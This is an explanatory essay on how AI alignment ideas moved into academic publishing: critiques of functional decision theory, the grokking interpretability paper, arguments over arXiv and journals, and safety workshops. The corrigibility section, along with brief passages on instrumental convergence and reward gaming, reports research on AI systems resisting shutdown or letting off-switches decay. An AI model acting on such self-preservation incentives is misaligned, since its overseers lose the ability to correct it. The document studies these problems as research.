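The objections to the theory itself were harder to answer. If the agent's function outputs "take one box", it does so as a matter of mathematics, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate the alternative, she has to suppose something mathematically impossible. If she reasoned as mathematicians do in proofs by contradiction, she could derive anything from that supposition, including that box B is both empty and full. Schwarz added that if an agent supposes a mathematical falsehood while remaining certain of arithmetic, her beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. It was also unclear what she should hold fixed when she supposes a different output in this problem, including whether her function's outputs in other problems would change too.

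Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can likewise reason sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison works best while the agent doesn't know what her function will output, but the ideal agent in their examples is almost certain she will take one box and must still imagine taking two.

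Schwarz suggested that the agent could avoid the impossibility by supposing that she is *the kind of agent* who takes two boxes. The preprint rejects a similar proposal because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual function, so one would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. But if the agent had always been of another kind, the predictor would have modelled another function, and nothing impossible would have happened. Schwarz's version therefore seems to avoid this objection.

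The paper also relied on a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences and beliefs obey certain rules acts as if maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares stated that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce covered their theory. Joyce had written that evidential and causal theorists share the theorem's assumptions and disagree only about how an agent should imagine the outcomes of her acts. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that this is also true of functional theorists.

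Schwarz doubted this, because the theorem does place conditions on what an agent believes when she supposes that she performs an act. Those beliefs must obey the laws of probability, and they must include the belief that she performs the act. The second condition fails in blackmail cases. If the theory recommends refusing to pay, a good predictor never makes the threat, so the agent never gets to refuse. Joyce's general remark does not answer this. Schwarz considered a representation theorem optional, so Yudkowsky and Soares would have done better to leave the claim out.

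### What it means to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument was that people who follow functional decision theory get more of what they want. Schwarz replied that this depends on whom one counts. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin someone unless they make a single payment of $1. The functional theorist refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thought refusing was insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Among people who have already received the threat, those who pay do far better. Functional theorists do better only if one also counts the people the blackmailer left alone.

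Schwarz agreed that the wider count was worth considering, but its result depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish functional theorists. Yudkowsky and Soares excluded such cases as unfair. By their informal definition, which they could not make precise, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, and not on how she decides. As Schwarz noted, a causal theorist can object that Newcomb's problem isn't fair either, because the outcome also depends on what is in box B, which the agent can't control.

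Schwarz later described a case called "Newcomb's Revenge" in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, in which a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she thinks that the agent *would take two boxes in the original problem*. Everyone takes both boxes in this case, so committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and committed two-boxers with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated a case like this and ruled it out because it punishes an agent for what she would do in a different problem. One of Schwarz's readers replied that people constantly reward others for seeming trustworthy, while very few look for trustworthy people to punish. This is plausible, but it makes functional decision theory's advantage depend on which predictors an agent is likely to meet.

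In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, someone is deciding whether to have a child. Having one would make this person miserable, though a miserable life is better than never having existed. The person's father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, this person would probably never have existed. A functional decision theorist therefore has the child and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist with the same father stays childless and is better off.

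Defenders of the theory reply that the comparison is unequal, because only the functional theorist has a father who follows the same theory. If the causal theorist's father also shared his child's theory, the causal theorist would probably never have been born. This is a good answer to the claim that causal theorists do better in general, but it doesn't make the recommendation look more sensible to a person who already exists and is choosing misery in order to have been born.

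### MacAskill's bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the next detailed critique after Carl Shulman suggested a quick way to find out why many LessWrong readers took the theory seriously and academic decision theorists did not. In the central example of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so her choice won't affect how anyone treats her later.

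Functional decision theorists take Left. If their function's output is "Left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and put no bomb there, so they save $100. Before the prediction, this is a good policy for anyone who values avoiding death at less than $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶. But the agent can see the bomb, and MacAskill argued that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the better one, and that any plausible decision theory must respect this.

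Abram Demski of MIRI answered that MacAskill was judging a bet after seeing its outcome. In his view, an agent who takes Left has followed the policy with the best prospects and been extraordinarily unlucky. This clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it, because the agent in front of the bomb, unlike a gambler who has already lost, can still take Right. Another commenter pointed out that the description leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, then an agent who does see one knows that the predictor made a mistake, and can take Right without abandoning policy-based reasoning.

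MacAskill also argued that most predictors don't run the agent's decision function. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor can do better than chance by asking people where they are from. Functional decision theorists would apparently treat this as mere correlation and take both boxes, although one-boxing was supposed to motivate their theory. Demski thought that taking both might be right when the prediction is that crude.

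Another problem for functional decision theory was deciding when two machines run the same function. MacAskill imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on what the minus sign means in that country, and he saw no deeper fact about the matter. Demski replied that anyone who thinks a mind is a kind of computation already needs such a fact.

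Demski, a sympathetic reader from MIRI, conceded more about the paper than about the theory. He thought MIRI's work on logical induction largely answered Schwarz's worry about probability, but admitted that it had not yet produced the suppositions the theory needs. He called defining them "a grave difficulty", though he expected causal theorists to face it too. He also agreed with the referee that the paper had "dropped the ball" by claiming superiority in fair problems without giving even a simple setting in which "fair" had an exact meaning.

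### The paper that a journal accepted

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defended the same theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of philosophy's most prestigious journals. Ben Levinstein is an academic decision theorist. The article was not a rewrite of the rejected paper. Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented an earlier version, containing the main argument, at a philosophy workshop in Seattle in May 2017, before Yudkowsky and Soares posted their preprint. The main differences between the two papers therefore can't be due to Schwarz's report.

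The largest difference is in the examples. An anonymised manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* omits the transparent boxes, the stranded traveller and the blackmail case in which functional theorists refuse to pay. It includes the original Newcomb's problem, but with the caveat that intuitions about it are divided, so "it cannot be counted as dispositive". The argument relies instead on cases where Levinstein and Soares expected even opponents to find the causal theorist's choice hard to defend.

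In a problem Ahmed devised, Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already decided where to look, based on a perfect prediction of her choice. For $1 she can buy a truly random coin to choose for her, which would give her a 50% chance of surviving, worth $500 to her. A causal theorist treats Death's location as independent of her own choice, so at least one of staying and fleeing always looks worth $500 or more. The coin looks worth only $499 after its price, so she declines it and dies in the city where Death predicted she would be.

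Some causal theorists might adjust their theory to avoid this result, so Levinstein and Soares added a case that they thought was a problem for every standard version. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to the agent, who can now also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which she values at $1,501.

| Agent's choice | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
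|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus has a lower payoff than either city wherever Death is, so a causal theorist never climbs it. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so the only possible outcomes are those in which the two are in the same place. Functional and evidential theorists both climb Olympus and get 500, while a causal theorist dies in a city and gets 0. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) said that functional decision theory outperformed all earlier theories in every case considered, but the manuscript does not support this claim.

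To distinguish their theory from evidential decision theory, Levinstein and Soares replaced the smoking lesion case with one about a letter. An honest predictor sends the letter only if either the agent's house has no termites and she will pay $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. Paying would therefore be evidence that the house has no termites, but it wouldn't get rid of any. Evidential theorists pay, while causal and functional theorists refuse. The preprint also contains this case, but the manuscript bases its objection to evidential decision theory on it from the start and explains in a note why the usual defence of the theory doesn't apply.

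The manuscript also gives more space to opposing views. It examines Joyce's account of how a causal theorist should deliberate when each choice makes the other look better, and grants that the account comes close to the right answer in one well-known case. It then discusses an example of Joyce's that seemed to count against functional decision theory. It does not claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers the theory, or that the theory does best in all fair problems. The preprint is optimistic about handling impossible suppositions, while the manuscript states that "for fdt to be successful, a more worked out theory is necessary". The preprint also differs in tone, describing the desert where drivers abandon untrustworthy travellers as "stacked high with the corpses" of agents who would take both transparent boxes.

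Some of Schwarz's complaints also apply to the accepted paper, whose manuscript doesn't mention Fisher, cites Gauthier only briefly, and doesn't fill the theory's central gap. Its acceptance counts against the idea that philosophers would not publish the theory at all, or would not publish anything by a MIRI researcher. It suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares's paper failed partly because of how they argued for the theory. The comparison is limited, though, because the two papers went to different referees, and journals this selective reject many good submissions.

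### Discussion since 2020

The article brought the theory into the academic literature, though it seems to have persuaded few philosophers. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), by Alexander Kocurek of the University of California, San Diego, addresses the problem of impossible suppositions. Philosophers of language had studied counterpossibles, statements about what would be true if something impossible were true, long before MIRI needed them. Kocurek cites both papers on the theory, as well as Schwarz's blog post and MacAskill's critique, which were published online rather than in a journal.

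Other philosophers mention the theory as one option among several. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), Isaacs and Levinstein noted that functional decision theorists, like evidential ones, take one box in Newcomb's problem, so one-boxing alone can't show what is wrong with evidential decision theory.

Levinstein apparently does not hold the theory. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a hostile forum post, first counted him as the theory's only academic supporter, then corrected the number to "literally zero". This is a critic's estimate, not a survey. Philosophers sometimes publish defences of views they don't accept, and publication in a journal doesn't mean that the referees believed the conclusion.

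More people share the intuition behind the theory than accept the theory itself. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supported one-boxing with transparent boxes. They were thinking about what it would be good to commit to. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) traces the long dispute to a difference in aims. Academic decision theorists mostly ask which act is rational for someone already in a situation, while MIRI's researchers wanted to know what kind of agent to build. MacAskill had made a similar point, writing that the theory was "not playing the same game" as its rivals. If that is right, referees in decision theory were judging the theory as an answer to a different question from the one it addressed, and the rejected paper encouraged this by presenting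 the theory as a direct competitor.

### Alignment philosophy written for journals

The Center for AI Safety paid philosophers to work on alignment through its 2023 CAIS Philosophy Fellowship, whose fellows included doctoral students, postdocs and professors. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 for the fellowship, competition prizes and a workshop on adversarial robustness. According to the center's fellowship page, the fellows produced eighteen papers, on topics including how to keep an AI system correctable and what might happen if several powerful systems existed at once.

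*CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* collects draft papers that the fellows posted on the Alignment Forum to get feedback. The feedback was not always useful. When Simon Goldstein posted a proposal for AI systems whose goal is to be shut down, a reader objected that others had suggested it before. Goldstein asked where, and the reader answered that they hadn't kept track because the idea wasn't useful. Schwarz had also complained that predecessors were left out, but he had named them.

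The fellowship also led to a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, edited by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of the fellows, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director. The issue gave alignment philosophers a venue that had asked for their work, but it is weaker evidence of outside approval than the *Journal of Philosophy* article because the people who organised the research helped choose what it printed. The journal continued to publish on the subject. *What Is AI Safety?* (June 2025) argued that the field should include all efforts to prevent harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and should judge each on its merits.

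The decision theorist J. Dmitri Gallow tested an argument that alignment researchers had relied on for years. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, AI systems with very different final goals would all seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival, and this could bring them into conflict with people. Gallow modelled an agent whose desires are unknown and asked which choices it would tend to make. He found that it would tend to preserve its own desires and keep its options open, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. He concluded that the thesis gives only weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

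Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted in *Philosophy of AI* that some traditional versions of the argument may fail under Gallow's assumptions, but they considered the matter unsettled. Real AI systems do not get their goals at random, so a result that assumes total ignorance about those goals may not apply to them. Goldstein had been a fellow alongside Gallow, so this citation is weak evidence of interest from outside the programme.

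In another paper from the fellowship, published in *AI & Society* in 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model to plan and act, lower the risk of losing control of AI. Such agents store their goals and plans in ordinary language, which people can read and change. The philosopher Inchul Yum replied in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2024 that if goals are that easy to specify, criminals and hostile states can specify theirs too.

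## How a forum post on grokking became a conference paper

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) appeared on the Alignment Forum in August 2022 and explained how a small neural network had learned a kind of addition. arXiv's moderators rejected the post twice, the second time after Neel Nanda had it typeset like a scientific paper. A longer version appeared at ICLR in 2023. Both versions are public, so readers can see how much of the accepted paper was already in the post.

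Neither author worked for a nonprofit. Nanda had left the AI company Anthropic a few months earlier and, in *Interlude*, described himself as taking time off and "poking around at some independent research". He was still independent when he discussed the work on the podcast AXRP (2023). But he published on the same forums as the nonprofits and had similar funding, in his case from a grant programme linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The case is therefore more informative about publishing on forums than about nonprofits as employers.

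### What grokking is

Grokking is a delayed kind of learning that OpenAI researchers first reported. A network quickly memorises its training examples but fails on all others. If training continues long after there seems to be nothing left to learn, the network rather suddenly starts to get new examples right too.

Nanda studied this with addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 comes to 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 30% of these sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on new sums climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

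### How the network adds

To find out what the network had learned, Nanda worked backwards from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability. He found that the network turns each input number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. The sum wraps around after a full turn, as clock arithmetic requires.

A clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, makes the method short enough to follow by hand. Each hour takes up 360° ÷ 7, or about 51.4°. The sum 4 + 5 then goes as follows:

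1. The number 4 becomes the angle 205.7°, which the network represents by its cosine and sine, −0.90 and −0.43. The number 5 becomes 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97.
2. The network combines these using a school identity, cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. This gives (−0.90 × −0.22) − (−0.43 × −0.97) = −0.22. The matching identity for the sine gives 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, the position of the number 2.
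3. Each possible answer *c* gets a score, the cosine of the angle between this position and the position of *c*. The score is highest, at 1, when the two coincide, so the answer is 2.

The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.62. That margin is comfortable, but on a clock with 113 hours some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network solves this by running the calculation at several frequencies at once and adding the scores. On the seven-hour clock, a second frequency might use steps of 102.9° where the first uses 51.4°:

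| Possible answer | Score at 51.4° per hour | Score at 102.9° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer now leads by 1.60 instead of 0.38, because wrong answers that score well at one frequency score worse at the other. The network that Nanda analysed most closely used five frequencies.

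People can find patterns in a network's weights that have little to do with how it works, so the most convincing evidence comes from interfering with the network. Nanda and colleagues found that its errors rose sharply when they deleted any one of the five frequencies from its output, and that it did slightly better than before when they deleted everything except the five. A weighted sum of the five cosines also explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

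Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could watch it form during training. They tested how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the sums without using the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied more and more on trigonometry, although its answers to new sums stayed bad. Those answers improved only at the end of this gradual change, in what looked like a sudden jump, as the network shed what it had memorised. The training procedure penalised large weights, which favoured the trigonometric method because it works with smaller weights than memorising does.

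### From the post to the paper

Nanda first printed the forum post to a PDF and submitted that to arXiv. After the moderators rejected it, he paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the standard typesetting system in computer science. The moderators rejected this version too and gave no reason. Other researchers on LessWrong had blamed the formatting of the first version. One had heard that an arXiv moderator thought well of the content, and another had got a Word document accepted by making it look like LaTeX. Formatting may well explain the first rejection, but it is a less likely reason for the second.

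By January 2023, arXiv had accepted a rewritten version. ICLR also accepted the paper, by Nanda and colleagues, and its programme lists it as an oral presentation and a "top 25% paper". The new version had three more authors: Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jess Smith, who was independent. The text, layout and affiliations had all changed, so nobody can tell which change persuaded arXiv's moderators.

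The forum post already contained the paper's central discovery, including the trigonometric algorithm, one of the two main measurements of progress, and the finding that the mechanism forms well before the network's answers improve. The new authors mostly made the result better supported and easier to follow. In the post, Nanda wrote that he had looked at several models "but not exhaustively". Chan and Smith repeated the analysis with other random starting points and network designs, and Chan also tried other clock sizes. Steinhardt suggested presenting the work as a search for "progress measures", a term from a recent paper by the theorist Boaz Barak and colleagues.

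The paper also gave less space to Nanda's bolder ideas. The post opened with the claim that grokking is "really about phase changes". Nanda suspected that any mechanism whose parts are useless without one another will form abruptly, and that a large model's smooth improvement is the sum of many such small jumps. He labelled this speculation and admitted he had not defined several of its main terms, and the paper put these ideas in an appendix.

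A more technical finding also became less prominent in the paper. Other researchers had tied grokking to "slingshots", spikes in a network's error during training. Nanda traced the spikes in his own runs largely to rounding. Once the network had memorised its examples well, the computer rounded some of the remaining errors to zero, which had the same effect as dropping those examples from training. Storing the numbers with more digits removed most of the problem. The paper's main text describes the slingshot theory without mentioning the rounding errors.

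The forum post already had most of the paper's main claims and evidence, which supports the view that the venue made the difference. But ICLR's referees never saw the forum version. They might have asked for the extra checks on other networks that the paper added, so they could have rejected the original for a good reason.

Nanda later said that he found academic conventions tedious and that Chan had done almost all the work of meeting them, but he thought the writing, ideas and experiments had become much better in the process. The paper received over 100 citations in less than a year. Nanda called a decent share of them "semi-fake" because they were only there to show that mechanistic interpretability exists. He guessed that less than half of the paper's benefit to the field came from publishing it academically, and gave more credit to a Twitter thread with about 300,000 views.

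He also thought people overrated the result. Grokking appears only when the amount of data is just right, and the methods that worked on clock arithmetic are not much use on real language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have shown most completely how to track a mechanism as it forms. Later researchers explained grokking as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a more efficient general one, and correctly predicted from this that a network could also "ungrok" and lose its general solution.

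### Why alignment researchers used a forum

The developers of LessWrong built the Alignment Forum for fast and open review. At its launch, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference instead. In *Welcome & FAQ!*, published as the forum approached its third birthday, they added that anybody can link to a post and that readers' votes provide a "distributed rating of quality".

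Only 50 to 100 members could post directly on the Alignment Forum, however. Other people's submissions appeared immediately on LessWrong, and a decision about the Alignment Forum took up to three days. Anyone turned down would get at least a sentence of explanation, which arXiv did not give Nanda.

It is unclear how much reviewing the forum's readers did. By 2021 the forum had about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or four or five comments a post. Nanda and Lieberum's post, which the site's editors highlighted, has 18 comments there, eight of them by Nanda. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* argued that deep feedback was hard to get for work that stayed on the forum or arXiv, and that referees at a big conference would probably give useful reviews, but not with alignment in mind. It gave MIRI's logical induction as an example of work that was hard to get accepted at traditional venues,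 although a short version had appeared at TARK in 2017.

In 2022 Jan Kirchner and colleagues gathered alignment research from forums, arXiv and elsewhere for *Researching Alignment Research*. They found a fast-growing field with several subfields, each with its own ways of communicating. Researchers spread their ideas over many media to exchange them quickly, which made it hard for young researchers to get an overview of the field.

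According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the time it takes to write a paper strongly deters people who expect human-level AI soon. The article also notes that machine learning academics have themselves largely abandoned established journals for preprint servers. A preprint seems a reasonable compromise, since it is nearly as quick as a post and academics can find it.

### The case for arXiv and what conversion costs

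Within two weeks of the grokking post, Jan Brauner, an AI safety researcher, made the case on the forums for putting some forum posts on arXiv. A post on arXiv shows up in Google Scholar, reaches people who follow arXiv's newsletters, and can accumulate citations, which attract more readers. It also establishes who had the idea first, and academics are more comfortable citing it. Brauner thought that most posts didn't belong there, but that submitting one that already looked like a paper could take less than an hour.

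A consultant who used to summarise research for governments and companies supported him, saying that those searches had almost always excluded anything that was not in Google Scholar or a similar repository. If that is typical, good forum posts went unread for reasons unrelated to their quality. One sceptic replied that anyone who searches the web for an AI safety topic finds the forums first anyway. That may be true, but it helps only people who already know the field's terms.

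Brauner's estimate of the effort was harder to defend. Nanda tried the quick method and reported that it didn't work. A mathematician with 28 papers on arXiv said he had never had a problem and usually needed less than 15 minutes, but he had written his submissions as papers from the start. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wanted a much higher bar. His rule of thumb was that a post probably shouldn't go on arXiv if its content had taken less than 300 hours of work. He didn't want safety researchers to annoy the moderators, who had told some professors that they would probably reject papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project.

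David Manheim, who writes for both forums and journals, answered with three papers that had started on the forums. He and his co-authors estimated the time that each one took:

| Paper | Original work | Turning it into a paper | Citations by August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of Goodhart's law (how a measure fails once people aim at it) | Under 300 hours, plus about 50 of discussion | About 100 hours | 57 |
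| Why people work on agent foundations | Under 20 hours of writing | 89 hours logged by Issa Rice, plus 20–60 by Manheim | None indexed after about a year |
| A model of the risks from transformative AI | 1,000–3,000 hours | A few dozen hours of paid editing, about $2,000 | None indexed after about a year |

The first two papers got onto arXiv with less original work than Hendrycks's rule requires, so the rule is too strict as a prediction of what moderators accept. But converting them took far longer than Brauner suggested. Rice's 89 hours, the only figure anyone logged at the time, were more than four times what Rice spent writing the original post. Manheim said much of the conversion time went into further writing, figures and citations, all of which improved the paper. He saw no such value in adopting a scholarly style or struggling with margins in LaTeX.

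Only seven of the Goodhart paper's 57 citations came in its first year, so it was too early to judge the other two papers. Even so, one success in three doesn't show that posting a paper on arXiv creates an audience. The Goodhart paper's subject also interests economists and machine learning researchers who have no view on AI risk, while few people outside the field wonder why people work on agent foundations.

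### Whether refereed papers are worth the time

In 2023 David Krueger's *Publish or perish* moved the argument from preprints to refereed papers. Krueger urged researchers to submit to machine learning venues and offered a cynical reason why they might not. Someone who doesn't publish has a "moat", since people who want to work on the topic have to come and talk to them, and stronger scientists don't compete. Several readers found this far-fetched because anybody can read a forum post for free. One suggested that researchers find academic writing boring and therefore exaggerate the effort it takes.

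Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher whose work is close to neuroscience, gave the fullest reply. He feared that such papers could halve some people's output. He agreed that somebody should explain alignment to machine learning researchers, but said that academics like Krueger were doing so all the time and would continue. If anything, he thought the field was already putting too much effort into it. He compared alignment to climate modelling, where he would want specialists to spend most of their time working with one another in their own jargon.

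Byrnes also doubted that a refereed paper is a good way to reach outsiders. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same hours on journal articles. He sometimes read a paper closely and contacted its author, who told him he might be the first person to read it that closely apart from the author's collaborators and the referees.

Manheim replied that Byrnes had a PhD and was unusually good at approaching scientists. Someone early in their career, without either advantage, needs a record that strangers can check. He also thought that researchers who weigh only the effects on themselves will publish too little, because most of the value of a publication goes to other people. Byrnes answered that academics have the opposite incentive, which leads them to oversell their results and split them into as many papers as possible.

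Both men were arguing from their own careers, and the grokking paper partly supports each of them. The work improved, as Manheim would expect, but it reached more people through Twitter, which fits Byrnes's view. Turning the post into a paper also took Nanda little work because Chan knew the conventions and was willing to apply them. A researcher without such a colleague faces something closer to Rice's 89 hours, and then peer review. After 2022, many nonprofit researchers decided that conference papers were worth the effort.

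### arXiv's new rules and authors without a university

Manheim had recommended starting with a preprint, which brings many of the benefits of a paper without the effort of review. The two rules that arXiv introduced in 2025 and 2026 have made this impossible for some kinds of work.

The endorsement rule of January 2026 changes little for unaffiliated authors, who already needed an established arXiv author to vouch for them. Those who know others in the field can probably still find an endorser, and in 2022 Brauner offered to endorse people or find someone who would. It will be harder for people who work alone and know other alignment researchers only from comment threads. An endorsement only gives an author the right to submit, and moderators can still reject the submission, as they did with Nanda's in 2022.

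The 2025 rule on surveys and position papers in computer science affects forum authors more. Brauner's list of work that belonged on arXiv included Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI might arrive, Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*, and Joe Carlsmith's report on the existential risk from power-seeking AI, which went up on arXiv more than a year after he first released it. A moderator could now class long arguments like these as position papers, and acceptance at a workshop is generally not enough to get a position paper onto arXiv. Few machine learning venues want hundred-page arguments about the future, so their authors would have to shorten them or publish them elsewhere. The rule would not have stopped the grokking paper, which reports experiments.

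Authors whom arXiv turns away have alternatives. When it rejected a PDF of Byrnes's series on brain-like AI, again without giving a reason, he put the series on OSF, another public archive, and was content with that. He guessed that the moderators might have disliked the layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the mixture of disciplines. Authors who want peer review can also try a specialist venue. *An Alignment Journal* announced one such journal, whose founders planned to experiment with paying reviewers.

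## The NeurIPS 2022 safety workshop and its successors

A workshop gives authors reviewers and an audience, which arXiv does not, and is less demanding than a main conference. MIRI was using workshops by 2015. The Center for AI Safety made a more ambitious attempt in December 2022, when it backed a NeurIPS workshop with $100,000 in prizes, half of them for authors who connected their work to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

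### "Corrigibility" and the first safety workshops

MIRI's "Corrigibility" appeared in January 2015 at a workshop on AI and ethics at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote it with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. They called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. A system with almost any goal has a reason to resist, since it will achieve less of that goal once it is off.

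One proposal they examined was to make the system indifferent to its off button. Let *U*ₙ be the value it gets from pursuing its normal goal and *U*ₛ the value it gets from shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the system receives *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it receives *U*ₛ plus a compensation:

E(*U*ₙ | not pressed) − E(*U*ₛ | pressed)

The system then expects the same total either way, so it gains nothing by preventing the press or by provoking it.

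The system also gains nothing from a working button. Suppose it expects a utility of 100 from pursuing its goal, and maintaining the button's wiring would reduce that by 1. If it maintains the wiring, it expects 99, whether or not anyone presses the button. If it doesn't, it expects 100, so it lets the wiring decay. For the same reason, it won't make sure that the programs it builds obey the button. Soares and his co-authors found no design that met all their requirements, and left the problem open.

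A paper that poses a problem without solving it is hard to place at a main conference, but other researchers soon published work on this problem in competitive venues. "The Off-Switch Game" (IJCAI 2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, showed that a robot unsure of what a person wants can have a reason to let that person switch it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later took up the shutdown problem in *Philosophical Studies*. Both articles cite the workshop paper. This is good evidence for the venue explanation, because the idea reached academics under its original name and without a stronger second version. The workshop paper is only one case, though, and it had few competitors on its subject in 2015.

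Safety workshops brought alignment researchers together with a larger group who studied the failures of existing systems. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) describes one at ICLR, where only 5 of the 35 accepted papers dealt with long-term safety or getting AI systems to share human values. Participants found connections between the two kinds of work. For example, a system that games its reward resembles an attacker looking for inputs that fool a network, but in this case the network gives out the reward. Participants also warned that a solution to a near-term problem might not be general enough to help with the long-term one.

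### The organisers, the call and the prizes

NeurIPS's *Workshops* lists five organisers for the 2022 Workshop on Machine Learning Safety. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt were professors at Berkeley, Victoria Krakovna worked at DeepMind, and Nicholas Carlini worked at Google. Krakovna had also helped to organise the 2019 workshop.

They invited papers on four subjects:

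- **Robustness:** making systems reliable under attack or in highly unusual situations.
- **Monitoring:** detecting misuse and finding out what a model can do that nobody intended.
- **Alignment:** building models that safely pursue human values that are hard to specify.
- **Systemic safety:** using machine learning against wider risks, such as cyberattacks.

The organisers described the workshop differently to different readers. The NeurIPS listing refers to "long-term and long-tail safety risks" and does not mention extinction, so a researcher who had never read an alignment forum could submit an ordinary paper on adversarial attacks. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), the announcement on a forum for effective altruists, called it the first workshop at a top machine learning conference, as far as the organisers knew, to "emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". The announcement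 also listed interpretability under monitoring and corrigibility, MIRI's old topic, under alignment, which showed forum readers that work on corrigibility was welcome.

The workshop's prizes gave some researchers a reason to read the arguments about extinction. The best papers shared $50,000. Another $50,000 went to authors who explained how their work related to existential risk, and the announcement required them to engage with existing arguments. Prizes made up nearly all of the roughly $110,000 budget. Entries for the second award are weak evidence of interest, however, because an author could add an appendix on existential risk for the money and never return to the subject.

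NeurIPS was already fairly selective about workshops in 2022, accepting 63 of 106 proposals, according to Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, the chairs who chose them. Forty-eight workshops met in person and fifteen online. The safety workshop met online on 9 December, so its authors missed the corridor conversations that draw many people to conferences.

### Twenty days of review

In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022*, Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) described a workshop as an informal venue for "work in progress and future directions". They still wanted three reviews for each paper and no more than three papers per reviewer, which, as written, is not much lighter than reviewing for a main conference.

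Workshop and main-conference reviews differ in the time available and in what reviewers judge. The safety workshop's deadline was 30 September, according to *ML Safety Newsletter 5*, and NeurIPS required all workshops to announce decisions by 20 October, with no extensions. That left twenty days, compared with twenty weeks for the main conference in 2026. Workshops usually save time by skipping the stage in which authors respond to reviewers. Reviewers also have less reason to insist on another experiment, since the work is unfinished and authors can add the experiment before submitting the paper elsewhere.

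Other workshops had similar timetables. TSRML (2022), a workshop on trustworthy and socially responsible machine learning that met online on the same day, gave its reviewers 18 days. It recommended a limit of six pages but did not enforce it, and it hid authors' names from reviewers. It posted accepted papers on its website but counted them as non-archival.

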